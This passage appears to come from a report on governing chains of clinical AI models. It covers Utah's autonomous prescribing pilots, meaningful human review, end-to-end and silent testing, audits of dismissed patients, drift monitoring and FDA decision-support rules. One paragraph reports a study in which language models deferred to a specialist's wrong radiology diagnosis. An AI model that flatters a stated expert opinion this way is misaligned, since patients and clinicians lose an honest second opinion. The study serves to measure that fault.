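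The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months. It binds the company to the oversight methods in its proposal, which can change only with every party's signature, and states that the permission is not an endorsement. Two other Utah pilots, both for renewing prescriptions, follow a similar pattern. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals that Doctronic's software issues in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's software to agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 cases, then on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. Monthly random samples follow.

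Stages of this size can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If physicians find no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 clean cases, the upper limit is 0.6%. Once physicians review only samples, they find faults slowly. If they checked 20 prescriptions a week and one in 200 was dangerous, they would find one about every ten weeks, after the patient had already received the medicine.

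The agreement rate is also a weaker test than it looks. Physicians who see the software's decision before forming their own are more likely to agree with it because of automation bias, so inattentive reviewers make the software more likely to pass. Having the physician decide first would give a much better measurement but would take more time.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and warned that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) criticised the pattern of reviewing an initial set of cases and then letting the software act, because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Both objections carry less weight for acne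 creams than for renewals of long-term medicines, because a poor choice of cream is easy to reverse.

### What a review has to be

The autonomy gradient that Liu and Liu proposed in November 2026 gives names to these steps. It has five levels, shown here with examples from pipelines described so far:

| Level | Liu and Liu's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A summary of the patient's notes |
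| A1 | Advisory decision support | The sepsis alert for the 71-year-old woman |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Utah's acne software for the first 100 patients |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The same software from the 101st patient |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software that keeps adjusting a patient's heart drugs over months |

At A2 the software prepares an action that is ready to carry out. Liu and Liu require a person to authorise it explicitly before its release, for that particular case and with adequate information. On a plain reading, this rules out signing 50 orders with one click, which is not specific to a case, and using a timer that releases an order unless someone objects, which is not explicit authorisation. It also rules out approval based on a summary that omits the head-injury patient's blood thinner, because even a physician who reads it carefully hasn't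 made an informed decision.

When a hospital moves from A2 to A3, the software begins to act without a person approving each case at the time. Liu and Liu want the hospital then to record what the software may do and under what conditions, to justify the software's authority with evidence from that hospital, and to reduce or suspend that authority when the conditions no longer hold. They apply their proposal to documented systems and invented scenarios but do not present this as evidence that delegated action is safe, and they consider it acceptable for a hospital to stay at A1 or A2.

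Utah may write a similar test into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language from 24 November that separates software that only assists, software that acts before a provider's review under an approved protocol, and software that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review". A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician checks "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it. The weekly samples in the acne pilot would not meet that standard. The state has asked for comments on the draft, which has no bill number yet.

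*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* similarly argues that requiring a human in the loop is not enough, and calls for minimum conditions for meaningful human control. Five conditions seem most important, though the evidence for them is uneven.

Reviewers need time. The pathologists made larger errors under time pressure, and physicians in the GPT-4 trial did better with the model but took longer. If a hospital set aside five hours instead of 20 for the 243 final alerts, each would get about 75 seconds, which is barely enough to open the notes.

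Reviewers also need evidence that did not come through the pipeline. In the invented case, the physician examined the woman, which no model could do. A reviewer who reads only the assessment and the quotations selected for it is in the same position as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, who wrote down their own answer first and still abandoned it in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the software was wrong.

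The reviewer's opinion can also bias the models. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave five LLMs 200 dental radiology cases. The models' accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0%, but fell to between 28.5% and 44.0% when the prompt added that a specialist favoured a wrong diagnosis. Their stated confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong. The researchers left the models' reasoning modes off, which probably made the effect larger, since reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to accept a clinician's wrong diagnoses in Lopez and colleagues' study. A physician who wants a second opinion from a model should still ask for it before giving their own.

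Reviewers need the authority to refuse approval, and refusing must be practical. In the AMIE study, a refusal meant a follow-up consultation, so reviewers at a clinic with no free appointments would feel pressure to approve. None of these experiments varied how hard it was to refuse, so the requirement that refusing be practical is based on common sense.

Reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. A physician who rejects a correct sepsis alert may never hear what happened to the patient. General warnings in a 20-hour course did not prevent the errors in the Pakistani trial. A hospital could report outcomes back to reviewers and mix in past cases with known answers, including some that the pipeline got wrong. One past case for every 20 alerts would add about an hour to the 20 hours of review, and the hospital would learn how often each reviewer catches a mistake.

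### Does a human at the end make a pipeline safe?

Suppose the reviewer of the 243 final alerts rejects two-thirds of the 98 false ones and 5% of the 145 true ones. The two-thirds figure is roughly the rate at which physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition who go on to treatment | 145 | 138 |
| Patients without it who go on to treatment | 98 | 33 |
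| Share of those treated who have the condition | 60% | 81% |
| Patients with the condition missed, out of 200 | 55 | 62 |

The reviewer spares 65 people unnecessary treatment, which improves safety if the treatment is risky. But the number of missed patients rises, as it did with a validation model that could only block alerts. A human at the end of the pipeline therefore protects patients from its harmful actions but not from its omissions, which are the greater danger in sepsis.

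*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly argues that human oversight matters most before high-consequence or irreversible actions and least as "a nominal final review". Dismissing a patient with sepsis can be as irreversible as giving a wrong drug, even though it produces no order for anyone to review.

A hospital with a few more hours of clinician time available could have the clinician read the 104 cases that the validation model would reopen. That would take about nine hours and could recover 16 patients, or roughly one every half-hour. If shared errors cut the 16 to five, each patient would take about an hour and three-quarters, still less than half of the four and a half hours per patient needed to review every screening flag.

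## Testing and monitoring the whole pipeline

A reviewer at the end of the pipeline can stop some false alarms but learns nothing about the patients the pipeline dismissed. To find out how many patients the pipeline misses, a hospital has to test all the stages together, both before the system goes live and for as long as it runs.

### What an end-to-end test measures

An end-to-end test runs every stage in order on a sample of all the patients the hospital would screen. It then compares the pipeline's final decision on each patient, including those the screening model dismissed, with the diagnosis. In the running example, the test would show that the pipeline alerts on 145 of the 200 patients with the condition, a sensitivity of 73%, and that 60% of its alerts are correct.

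Even accurate test reports on each of the three models would not give these figures, because separate reports don't show how often the models are wrong about the same patients. From those reports alone, the number of false alarms could be anywhere from 0 to 980.

Bedi and colleagues found that a stage's own score poorly predicts the result of a chain. Their chain of best components beat all eight single models at choosing tests efficiently and at interpreting laboratory values, but only one of the eight at diagnosis. Across the 34 systems they tested, efficiency in choosing tests had almost no correlation (−0.06) with diagnostic accuracy. Every patient had one of four abdominal conditions, so the study could not test whether a chain correctly dismisses healthy people. *VITAL* (2026), a review of how to validate AI in drug development, also concludes that tests of components cannot establish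 how a system performs. Only 35% of its sources raised the division of work among several models as a problem, compared with 87% for changes in performance over time.

Some test runs cover less of the pipeline than they seem to. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose developers first evaluated only its entry point and later the complete workflow. The two evaluations gave consistent results, but the developers warn other teams not to count on that and recommend that test software check that every stage ran.

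End-to-end results can also hide a broken stage. *RaV-IDP* (2026), on software that extracts data from documents, gives the example of a system that reads tables wrongly but still answers questions about them correctly, through luck or a fallback. In the running example, if the validation model failed and let every alert through, the pipeline's sensitivity would rise from 73% to 77%, and only the fall in positive predictive value, from 60% to 44%, would reveal the fault. A hospital therefore needs each stage's results as well as the end-to-end result, so that it can find the cause when the pipeline fails.

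The test also has to be large. With 10,000 patients and 200 true cases, a measured sensitivity of 73% has a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 78%. With 1,000 patients and 20 true cases, the interval runs from about 50% to 87%, which is too wide to be useful.

### From past records to live patients

The easiest way to test the whole pipeline is to replay past records. The software gives the pipeline each record as it stood at each hour, so the LLM doesn't read a discharge summary that a doctor wrote days later. A replay can cover tens of thousands of patients in a few days, but live data differ from stored data. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, the researchers carefully matched each input in the live hospital record to its counterpart in the stored data, but the distributions still differed once the model was running.

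Some faults become visible only after deployment. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a model that predicts respiratory failure and other outcomes. Its scores partly depended on how recently staff had ordered laboratory tests. When the results became outdated, the scores dropped, by 95% in one analysis, and a clinician could easily have mistaken the drop for recovery. Earlier researchers had looked for this kind of bias by resampling test data and found only a minor effect.

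The next step is to simulate the care pathway with a computer model of the ward, in which patients arrive, alerts fire and each alert waits until a nurse is free. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a scoping review, found 21 studies that had tested a decision-support tool this way, fewer than 3% of the 886 that had developed or evaluated one. The main search was in May 2023, so the share may have grown since. Nineteen studies measured outcomes for patients and six measured costs. None measured the effect on staff, although five used staff behaviour as an input, such as the chance that a clinician reads an alert and acts on it.

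If the running example's 10,000 patients arrive over a month, the 243 final alerts take about 80 minutes of staff time a day. This average doesn't show delays at busy times. A simulation could show how long a septic patient would wait if half of the alerts came in the evening, when one nurse covers two areas. The result depends heavily on the inputs. At Vanderbilt, clinicians acted on 42% of pop-ups and 4% of passive notices, so a simulation based on a guessed response rate would be of little use. A simulation that draws each model's errors independently would also predict 98 false alarms when the real number might be 294. The hospital can avoid this error by taking the three models' combined decisions on each patient from the replay.

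Running a model silently on live patients, with its results hidden from clinicians, tests the data connections and the timing. In *The silent trial*, researchers tested a model that predicts a blocked kidney in infants. Its area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a British team used the same approach to choose settings for chest X-ray software and prepare its safety documents before any radiologist saw a result.

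Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* included 75 trials, most of which reported measures such as the area under the curve. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that no formal guidelines exist, and an international project called CANAIRI is writing some. The most useful addition for a pipeline would be a record of how many patients each stage received, passed on and failed to process.

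In a staged release, staff first see the alerts in one ward or for one group of patients. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes this process for a model that predicts death after surgery. The model was slightly less accurate on new patients than it had originally been, and the hospital then used it in a subset of cases and recorded how clinicians responded. A hospital that chooses the first wards at random can also compare outcomes fairly. It could learn what the validation model adds by randomly assigning patients to a two-stage or three-stage version, which the ADVOCATE trial will not do.

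### Breaking the pipeline on purpose

Rare failures may not occur during a test, so the hospital has to cause them. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 120 school mathematics problems to a chain of four LLM stages and planted a wrong calculation and answer in the first stage's output. When each stage received only the previous stage's output, the fault reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 57% to 21%. When all the later stages also received the original problem, accuracy with the same fault was 60%. Most of that gain came from giving the problem to the stage immediately after the fault. Replacing the problem's words with blanks kept the prompt about as long but removed the benefit.

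The experiment used four small models with reasoning turned off, and for three of them the chain did worse than a single call to the same model, even without a fault. The result still supports giving the assessment and validation models the raw record, since a stage that can start again from the evidence can avoid repeating an earlier mistake.

Testers can also plant errors in clinical tasks. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) takes correct runs of an AI agent working in a medical record and changes one thing in each, such as the patient's identity, a test code or a dose (made ten times too large or too small). All 60 runs with a wrong code kept the same final answer as the correct version, so a check of the final answer alone would miss every one. The researchers also made 60 harmless changes, such as reordering fields. Without these, a validation model that objected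 to everything would get a perfect score.

Turning a stage off tests something different from corrupting its output. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) includes both kinds of fault, and replaces the output of a disabled stage with a placeholder that contains no answer. A hospital could plant faults like these while the pipeline runs silently:

| Planted fault | What a sound pipeline does |
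|---|---|
| The laboratory connection drops | Records "not enough data", not a low score |
| The screening model stops for an hour | Warns staff within minutes and records "not run" |
| A healthy patient arrives with the label "sepsis likely" | Rejects the label after reading the notes |
| A septic patient's summary omits the fever | Finds the fever in the raw record |
| Another patient's notes enter the file | Stops the case and calls a person |
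| The LLM doesn't answer in time | Sends the alert without the summary and marks it as unchecked |

The hospital should inject each fault many times, because a pipeline sometimes absorbs a fault. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) injected faults into running question-answering systems, found that some had no visible effect, and prioritised runs in which judges confirmed a fault at the chosen stage. For a hospital, the share of faults that the pipeline absorbs is also a useful result.

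### Auditing the patients the pipeline dismissed

Once the pipeline is live, nobody follows up most of the patients it dismisses, so the sensitivity calculated from hospital records is too high. Clinicians can correct for this by auditing a random sample of dismissed patients, checking their full records for the condition some weeks later.

The screening model in the running example dismisses 7,860 patients, 20 of whom have the condition. Suppose an audit of 1,000 of them finds no missed case. If the true share of missed cases is p, the chance of this result is:

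P(no missed cases in the sample) = (1 − p)^1,000

The chance that an audit of 1,000 records finds no missed cases falls to 5% when the share of missed cases among such records is about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, so a clean audit rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. But 0.3% of 7,860 patients is about 24. If the model found 180 cases and missed 24, its sensitivity would be 88%, and a clean audit cannot exclude that.

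A clean audit would also be lucky. With 20 missed cases among the 7,860, a sample of 1,000 contains two or three on average and none only about one time in 15. The likelier results leave more doubt:

| Missed cases found in 1,000 records | Estimated total missed | Estimated sensitivity | Sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 88% |
| 2 | 16 | 92% | 78% |
| 3 | 24 | 88% | 75% |
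| 5 | 39 | 82% | 69% |

At five minutes per record, the audit takes 83 hours, about twice as long as investigating all 243 final alerts at ten minutes each. Clinicians could find more missed cases in that time by reading more records from patients who scored just below the threshold. If 15 of the 20 missed patients were among the 1,860 with the highest scores, an audit that took half its records from that group would find four or five missed cases instead of two or three. The hospital would have to weight the results from each group by the group's size to estimate the total number of missed cases.

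Patients dismissed by the later models should be audited separately. The assessment and validation models together dismiss 1,897 patients, 35 of whom have the condition. That is one in 54, compared with one in 393 among those the screening model dismissed. A sample of 300 patients dismissed by the later models would therefore contain five or six with the condition.

An audit can find only what someone wrote down, so the true number of missed cases may exceed the audit's upper limit. Using an LLM to read the records would save most of the 83 hours, but the LLM might well miss the same patients as the assessment model.

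### Dividing one error budget among the stages

Suppose a hospital decides how many errors it can accept from the whole pipeline. It still has to decide how many each stage may make. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, offer a method for cascades in which each LLM either answers a question or passes it to the next model. They control the accepted-error risk, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question gets a wrong answer that some stage accepted. Each stage contributes:

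Contribution = P(the question reaches the stage, the stage accepts its own answer, and the answer is wrong)

At most one stage accepts an answer to each question, so the stages' contributions add up exactly to the total, even if the models' errors are related.

A stage's error rate counts only the questions it answered, so it differs from the stage's contribution to the accepted-error risk. If a stage answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it adds 2 percentage points to the accepted-error risk.

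The same arithmetic works for missed patients, because a pipeline dismisses each patient at most once:

| Stage | Patients dismissed | With the condition | Error rate among those dismissed | Share of the 200 true cases lost here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 7,860 | 20 | 0.25% | 10% |
| Assessment | 1,791 | 27 | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| Validation | 106 | 8 | 7.5% | 4% |
| Whole pipeline | 9,757 | 55 | 0.56% | 27.5% |

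The validation model has by far the highest error rate but misses the fewest cases, so the budget should use the last column. If the hospital divided the missed cases by all 10,000 patients instead, the pipeline's risk would be 0.55%, and even a pipeline that never raised an alert would have a risk of only 2%.

Sun and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Split the total budget among the stages, by cost or by how many questions reach each one, for example, and choose thresholds that fit. Do this for several possible splits.
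2. On new data, pick the split with the best balance of cost and accuracy, then freeze it.
3. On further new data for each stage, count the wrong answers it accepted, m, among all n questions. The stage passes if (m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no more than its budget.
4. Use the cascade only if every stage passes. Otherwise, switch to a fallback chosen in advance.

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the next question as an error, which makes the test stricter when there is little data. The method guarantees that the expected accepted-error risk of the whole procedure, including the decision whether to use the cascade, stays within the budget. This risk is an average over possible test samples and future questions, so a particular cascade that passes could still exceed the budget. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the test questions, and it does not cover wrong answers from the fallback.

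A hospital that could accept missing 15% of septic patients might allow each of three stages to miss 5%. If it tested a stage on 200 septic patients, that stage could miss at most nine, since (9 + 1) ÷ (200 + 1) is just under 5%. The running example's screening model misses 20 and would fail. Sun and colleagues use a separate test set for each stage. At 2% prevalence, three sets of 200 septic patients would require screening about 30,000 patients, all with reliable diagnoses.

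The method has been of limited practical use so far. It certified a cascade of three open models on all three general benchmarks at a budget of 45%, and the lowest budgets at which it did so were 30% to 40%, far too high for a hospital. The middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on every benchmark. The stage-by-stage results can still show a developer where to start. On a test of general knowledge with a budget of 30%, the first two stages used about two and two and a half times their allowances. Dividing the budget among stages can also make the test too strict. On the mathematics benchmark with a budget of 25%, the estimated total was 18%, but the method rejected the cascade because the last stage, at 3.12%, exceeded its allowance of 3.07%.

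### How deployed models spoil each other's data

The guarantee no longer holds when patients' records change, and a successful pipeline changes them. Suppose a patient gets antibiotics because of an early alert and her organs never fail. Her record now links a dangerous set of measurements to a good outcome, and a model trained on it will rate similar patients as lower risk.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this effect with the records of 130,000 intensive care patients from two US hospital systems. They trained models to predict death or acute kidney injury, then reversed the recorded outcome for some of the patients a model had correctly flagged, as if treatment had worked. They tested three situations: retraining one model repeatedly on such records, building a death model after a kidney model was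 already in use, and running both models at once. When both models ran at once, acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other model's prediction invalid.

| Situation and measure | No effect on care | Low use | High use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained death model, average specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Death model built after the kidney model, specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
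| Both at once, share of kidney predictions valid and correct | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Both at once, share of death predictions valid and correct | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

In the first two rows, low use means that 5% of correct alerts prevented the outcome, and high use means 50%. In the last two, staff acted on 10% or 75% of correct alerts. The researchers reset the threshold each time so that the model still found 90% of cases, so the damage appears as lower specificity. After one retraining at the 5% level, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27.

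*Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in October 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives final ranges of 9% to 39% for the loss of specificity after one retraining, 8% to 15% for the loss of specificity in a model built after another model, and 1% to 28% for the loss of effective accuracy when two models were used at once.

The losses from retraining look too large for such a small change in outcomes, probably because Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated low-risk, and that these patients would die. Such deaths are nearly impossible to predict, so a model that must find 90% of all deaths has to flag many more people. This would explain why specificity fell by 12 points at the 5% level but only seven more points at 50%. The simulation gives good reason to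 think that retraining on such records is risky, but its numbers depend heavily on the assumption about neglect.

Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs. One gave the new model data on which patients had already had an alert that staff acted on, and the other left those patients out. Both helped when few alerts had changed care, but neither did much for a model predicting death that was built after a kidney model was already in heavy use. Both also require the hospital to know which alerts staff acted on, which most hospitals don't record. When several models are in use at the same time, the researchers recommend rerunning every relevant model after any change in treatment.

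Evidence from real deployments suggests that the problem exists, but does not show that it is as large as in the simulation. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* acknowledges that a new version of a Scottish score had to learn from records made while general practitioners could already see the old score and act on it. The BEACON data suggest that the model influences the clinical behaviour its scores depend on, but they show only an association. At the four US health systems that switched versions of the Epic Sepsis Model, the rate of recorded sepsis stayed steady, which suggests that the effect there was small.

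The two-stage system at UC San Diego is probably another example. When it ran silently in spring 2024, nurses in the same emergency departments were already receiving alerts from COMPOSER alone. Some physicians may have written "possible infection" in their notes because of a COMPOSER alert, and the LLM then used those notes as evidence. If so, the silent trial overestimated how much the notes could add.

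These effects also make monitoring harder. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in septic patients. If doctors respond with fluids and steroids and the blood pressure holds, the model appears to overestimate risk. A hospital that adjusted the model to correct this would make it less sensitive because it had worked. Hiding the alerts from staff for a small random group of patients would avoid this confusion, but an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to allow that for sepsis.

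### When one component changes

Even an improvement to one model can harm some patients. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines a model that raised alerts for the 20% of patients with the highest scores and was updated to use laboratory results. The updated model flagged more of the admitted patients who had laboratory results. Among admitted patients without them, the share flagged fell by 72% to 80% in each of five racial groups, and from 6.3% to 0.7% among those insured by Medicaid.

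Freezing the original model and adding a separate term for laboratory results did not solve this, because patients with results still moved ahead of the others on the list. The hospital solved it by changing how it compiled the alert list rather than the model. In a pipeline, such a change would also affect which patients reach the assessment model, so the hospital would have to validate that model again even though the model itself had not changed.

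Vendor-hosted LLMs pose an additional problem, because the vendor can change or retire a version while the hospital's prompts and thresholds stay the same. A pipeline may perform worse with a better model, as the chain of best components did in Bedi and colleagues' study. *MDIA* reports that replacing the reasoning model appeared to worsen results in one version of the pipeline but clearly improved them in the next, which handled long conversations differently. The team now reruns all 525 test cases before adopting any new prompt or model.

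A hospital could do the same with a fixed set of past patients, but a real decline can go undetected in a modest set. Suppose the assessment model's sensitivity falls from 85% to 80% after an update. Among 200 patients with the condition, the new version might miss 20 that the old one found and find 10 that the old one missed. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. Running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, with only the old one visible to staff, would add cases and show how the new version handles current notes.

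The hospital's contract should require the vendor to announce changes, as the Duke University white paper *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends. The hospital can also detect unannounced changes by sending the same 50 invented patients through the pipeline every night. An LLM's answers vary a little from run to run, so a lasting change in the pattern of answers, not one different answer, would suggest that the pipeline had changed.

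Gradual changes are harder to notice. A useful quantity to watch is the share of patients each stage passes on, because the hospital knows it at once, without waiting for diagnoses. The assessment model in the running example forwards 349 of 2,140 flagged patients, or 16.3%. A standard method, the cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they are too large to be noise:

New sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + normal rate − this week's rate − allowance)

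If the rate falls to 14.3% and the allowance is half a percentage point, the sum grows by about 1.5 points a week and reaches an alarm limit of 6 in about four weeks. A single week's rate would probably not attract attention, because with 500 flagged patients a week it often varies by that much. *A global log for medical AI* applies the same method to differences in BEACON's accuracy between men and women over successive 18-day periods. An alarm shows only that something changed, and the cause might be the LLM, a new laboratory machine or an influenza outbreak. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, one hospital temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts because the mix of patients had changed so much.

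### Logs, stopping rules and incident reports

Finding the cause depends on what the pipeline recorded. For every patient, the log should link the runs of all the stages and include:

- the input each model received, with the time of each measurement
- the version of each model and prompt, and the threshold in force
- each output, including "not run" and "not enough data"
- who saw the alert, when, and what they did about it

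Dismissed patients need the same record as flagged ones. Without it, a clinician who discovers a missed case cannot tell which stage dismissed the patient. Vaid and colleagues considered the last item on the list essential for any later retraining. The log takes up storage and creates a privacy risk because it becomes a second copy of much of the medical record.

A hospital should decide in advance when to stop the pipeline. Joyce and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for performance and safety events, planning how to pause or disable the tool, and having a substitute way of working so that care continues. In a pipeline, the substitute depends on which stage has failed. If the LLM stages stop, sending every screening flag straight to nurses would give them 2,140 alerts instead of 243. At UC San Diego, a sensible fallback would be to return to the higher screening threshold of 0.6 until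 the LLM was working again. If the screening model stops, no alerts reach anyone, and staff need to know that the absence of an alert is no longer informative.

Someone also has to be able to intervene at any hour. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a speech in which Marcus Schabacker, head of the US medical device safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to intervene. The article distinguishes between overriding one output, suspending the tool across a unit and declaring it safe to restart, and suggests drills to test whether the arrangements work.

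Most hospitals already have a system for reporting safety incidents, but staff may not realise that an AI model played a part, and patients rarely know. Duke Health added an AI flag to its existing report form. According to Joyce and colleagues, a flagged report goes to a clinician who specialises in AI and a member of the AI governance team. They look for the cause with the two people accountable for the tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. Duke Health also records near misses, which happen more often than actual harm and can reveal a pattern earlier.

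Reports are still a poor way to find missed patients, because staff don't notice when an alert is missing. A hospital could have its software automatically open a report whenever a patient dies of sepsis, or enters intensive care with it, without the pipeline having raised an alert. These reports would over-represent the sickest of the missed patients, so they could not replace the random audit. But a reviewer would receive them within days and could use the log to find which stage had filtered out each patient.

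Sharing reports between hospitals would help most with rare faults. A single hospital might take years to recognise a fault that harms one patient in 50,000, while a hundred hospitals using the same software could see a pattern within weeks. ECRI has extended its reporting network for medical device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports. It also has an FDA contract to develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use, but Schabacker gave no timetable and named no participating hospitals.

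## How medical device rules treat a chain of models

US law may require someone outside the hospital to check a pipeline before patients rely on it, depending on whether the software counts as a medical device. Stages of the same pipeline can be classified differently. The maker of a device may need the FDA's permission to sell it, and generally has to follow quality rules and report injuries. These requirements don't apply to software that isn't a device.

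### What the US exemption requires

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system |
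| Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines |
| Recommendation | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition |
| Review | It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software |

The statute is brief, so much depends on how the FDA interprets it. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions the law did not contain. The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a small correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that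 the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The new guidance is not binding, even on the FDA.

The most useful change for software makers concerns tools that give a single answer. The FDA still thinks that software issuing one specific diagnosis or instruction fails the recommendation condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. One example is software that suggests a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could start enforcing the rules without a new law.

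Software for time-critical decisions still does not qualify, now mainly because it fails the review condition. The January correction deleted leftover mentions of such decisions from other parts of the text.

### The four conditions applied to each stage

The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. A screening model that runs every hour also has a problem with its inputs, because the FDA regards a vital sign taken at a single visit as ordinary medical information but repeated measurements as a pattern. In one of its examples, software reads hourly heart rate and oxygen levels from the record to warn of deterioration, and the FDA finds that it fails all four conditions.

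The line between a measurement and a pattern is hard to place. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements and gives examples instead of a cut-off. Software that interprets daily blood chemistry results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt, but software that estimates the size of a heart attack from 24 hours of repeated tests for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is a device.

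Now suppose the 10,000 patients in the running example are being screened for type 2 diabetes, and the clinician considers each alert at the patient's next routine visit. The FDA has not ruled on a pipeline like this, so the last column is an interpretation of its guidance.

| Stage | Sepsis | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Screening model | Device | Possibly exempt if a clinician sees the score and its basis; doubtful if only another model does |
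| Assessment model | Device as part of the alert | Probably exempt, or a device the FDA leaves alone, if it lists possible diagnoses with their evidence |
| Validation model that attaches warnings | Device as part of the alert | Probably exempt |
| Validation model that blocks alerts | Device as part of the alert | Doubtful, because the clinician never sees the blocked cases |

The assessment model has the best case for exemption. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that gives a professional a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, provided the professional reviews and finalises the list. The software may also read a radiologist's written report, but analysing the X-ray itself would make it a device.

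The doubtful entries all arise because the exemption covers recommendations to a health professional, and a model that dismisses a patient without notifying anyone makes no recommendation. In the running example, the clinician can review the basis for the 243 alerts but has nothing to review for the other 9,757 patients, 55 of whom have the condition. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, but the agency's examples all concern what the software displays.

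A company could avoid this stage-by-stage analysis by selling the pipeline as one product. The FDA treats a "function" as a distinct purpose of a product, and three models used together to detect sepsis arguably have one purpose. The agency would then judge the alert as a whole.

### Reviewing a recommendation that rests on another model's score

The review condition is the hardest for a chain to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe for the clinician the tool's purpose and intended patients, the inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what is known or missing for the patient being treated. The agency also expects each recommendation to be based on information the clinician can understand independently.

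A laboratory value meets that standard, but a screening score of 0.64 may not, because its meaning depends on the model, hospital and threshold. The FDA accepts another device's results as medical information if the software uses them as that device's FDA-required labelling describes. A cleared screening model's score could therefore be a legitimate input to an exempt assessment model. A model the hospital built itself has no such labelling, so the status of its score is unclear.

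One of the FDA's examples shows how demanding the condition can be. The software reads a patient's record, including the mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its use is not urgent, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still calls it a device because the clinician cannot see which information it considered, how its training cases differed from its test cases, or which variables drove the result. In a chain, the clinician would need to know those details for the screening model too, and whether the developers tested the assessment model on patients who had passed the screen.

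A practical test is whether the clinician could reach the same conclusion with the score hidden. If the assessment of a patient who may have diabetes quotes two high blood sugar results and a family history, they could, and the score only explains why the case was flagged. If the evidence is thin and the recommendation depends on the score, the clinician has to trust a model they cannot inspect. The sepsis calculator at UC San Diego would have trouble passing this test even without the time pressure, because a physician could check the findings but not the tuned weights that turn them into a ranking.

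Meeting the condition also doesn't mean that clinicians will review anything. Under the law, the condition depends on what the software is intended to make possible, and the FDA suggests usability testing only "in some cases". In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians could see the sources but still sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Several functions in one product

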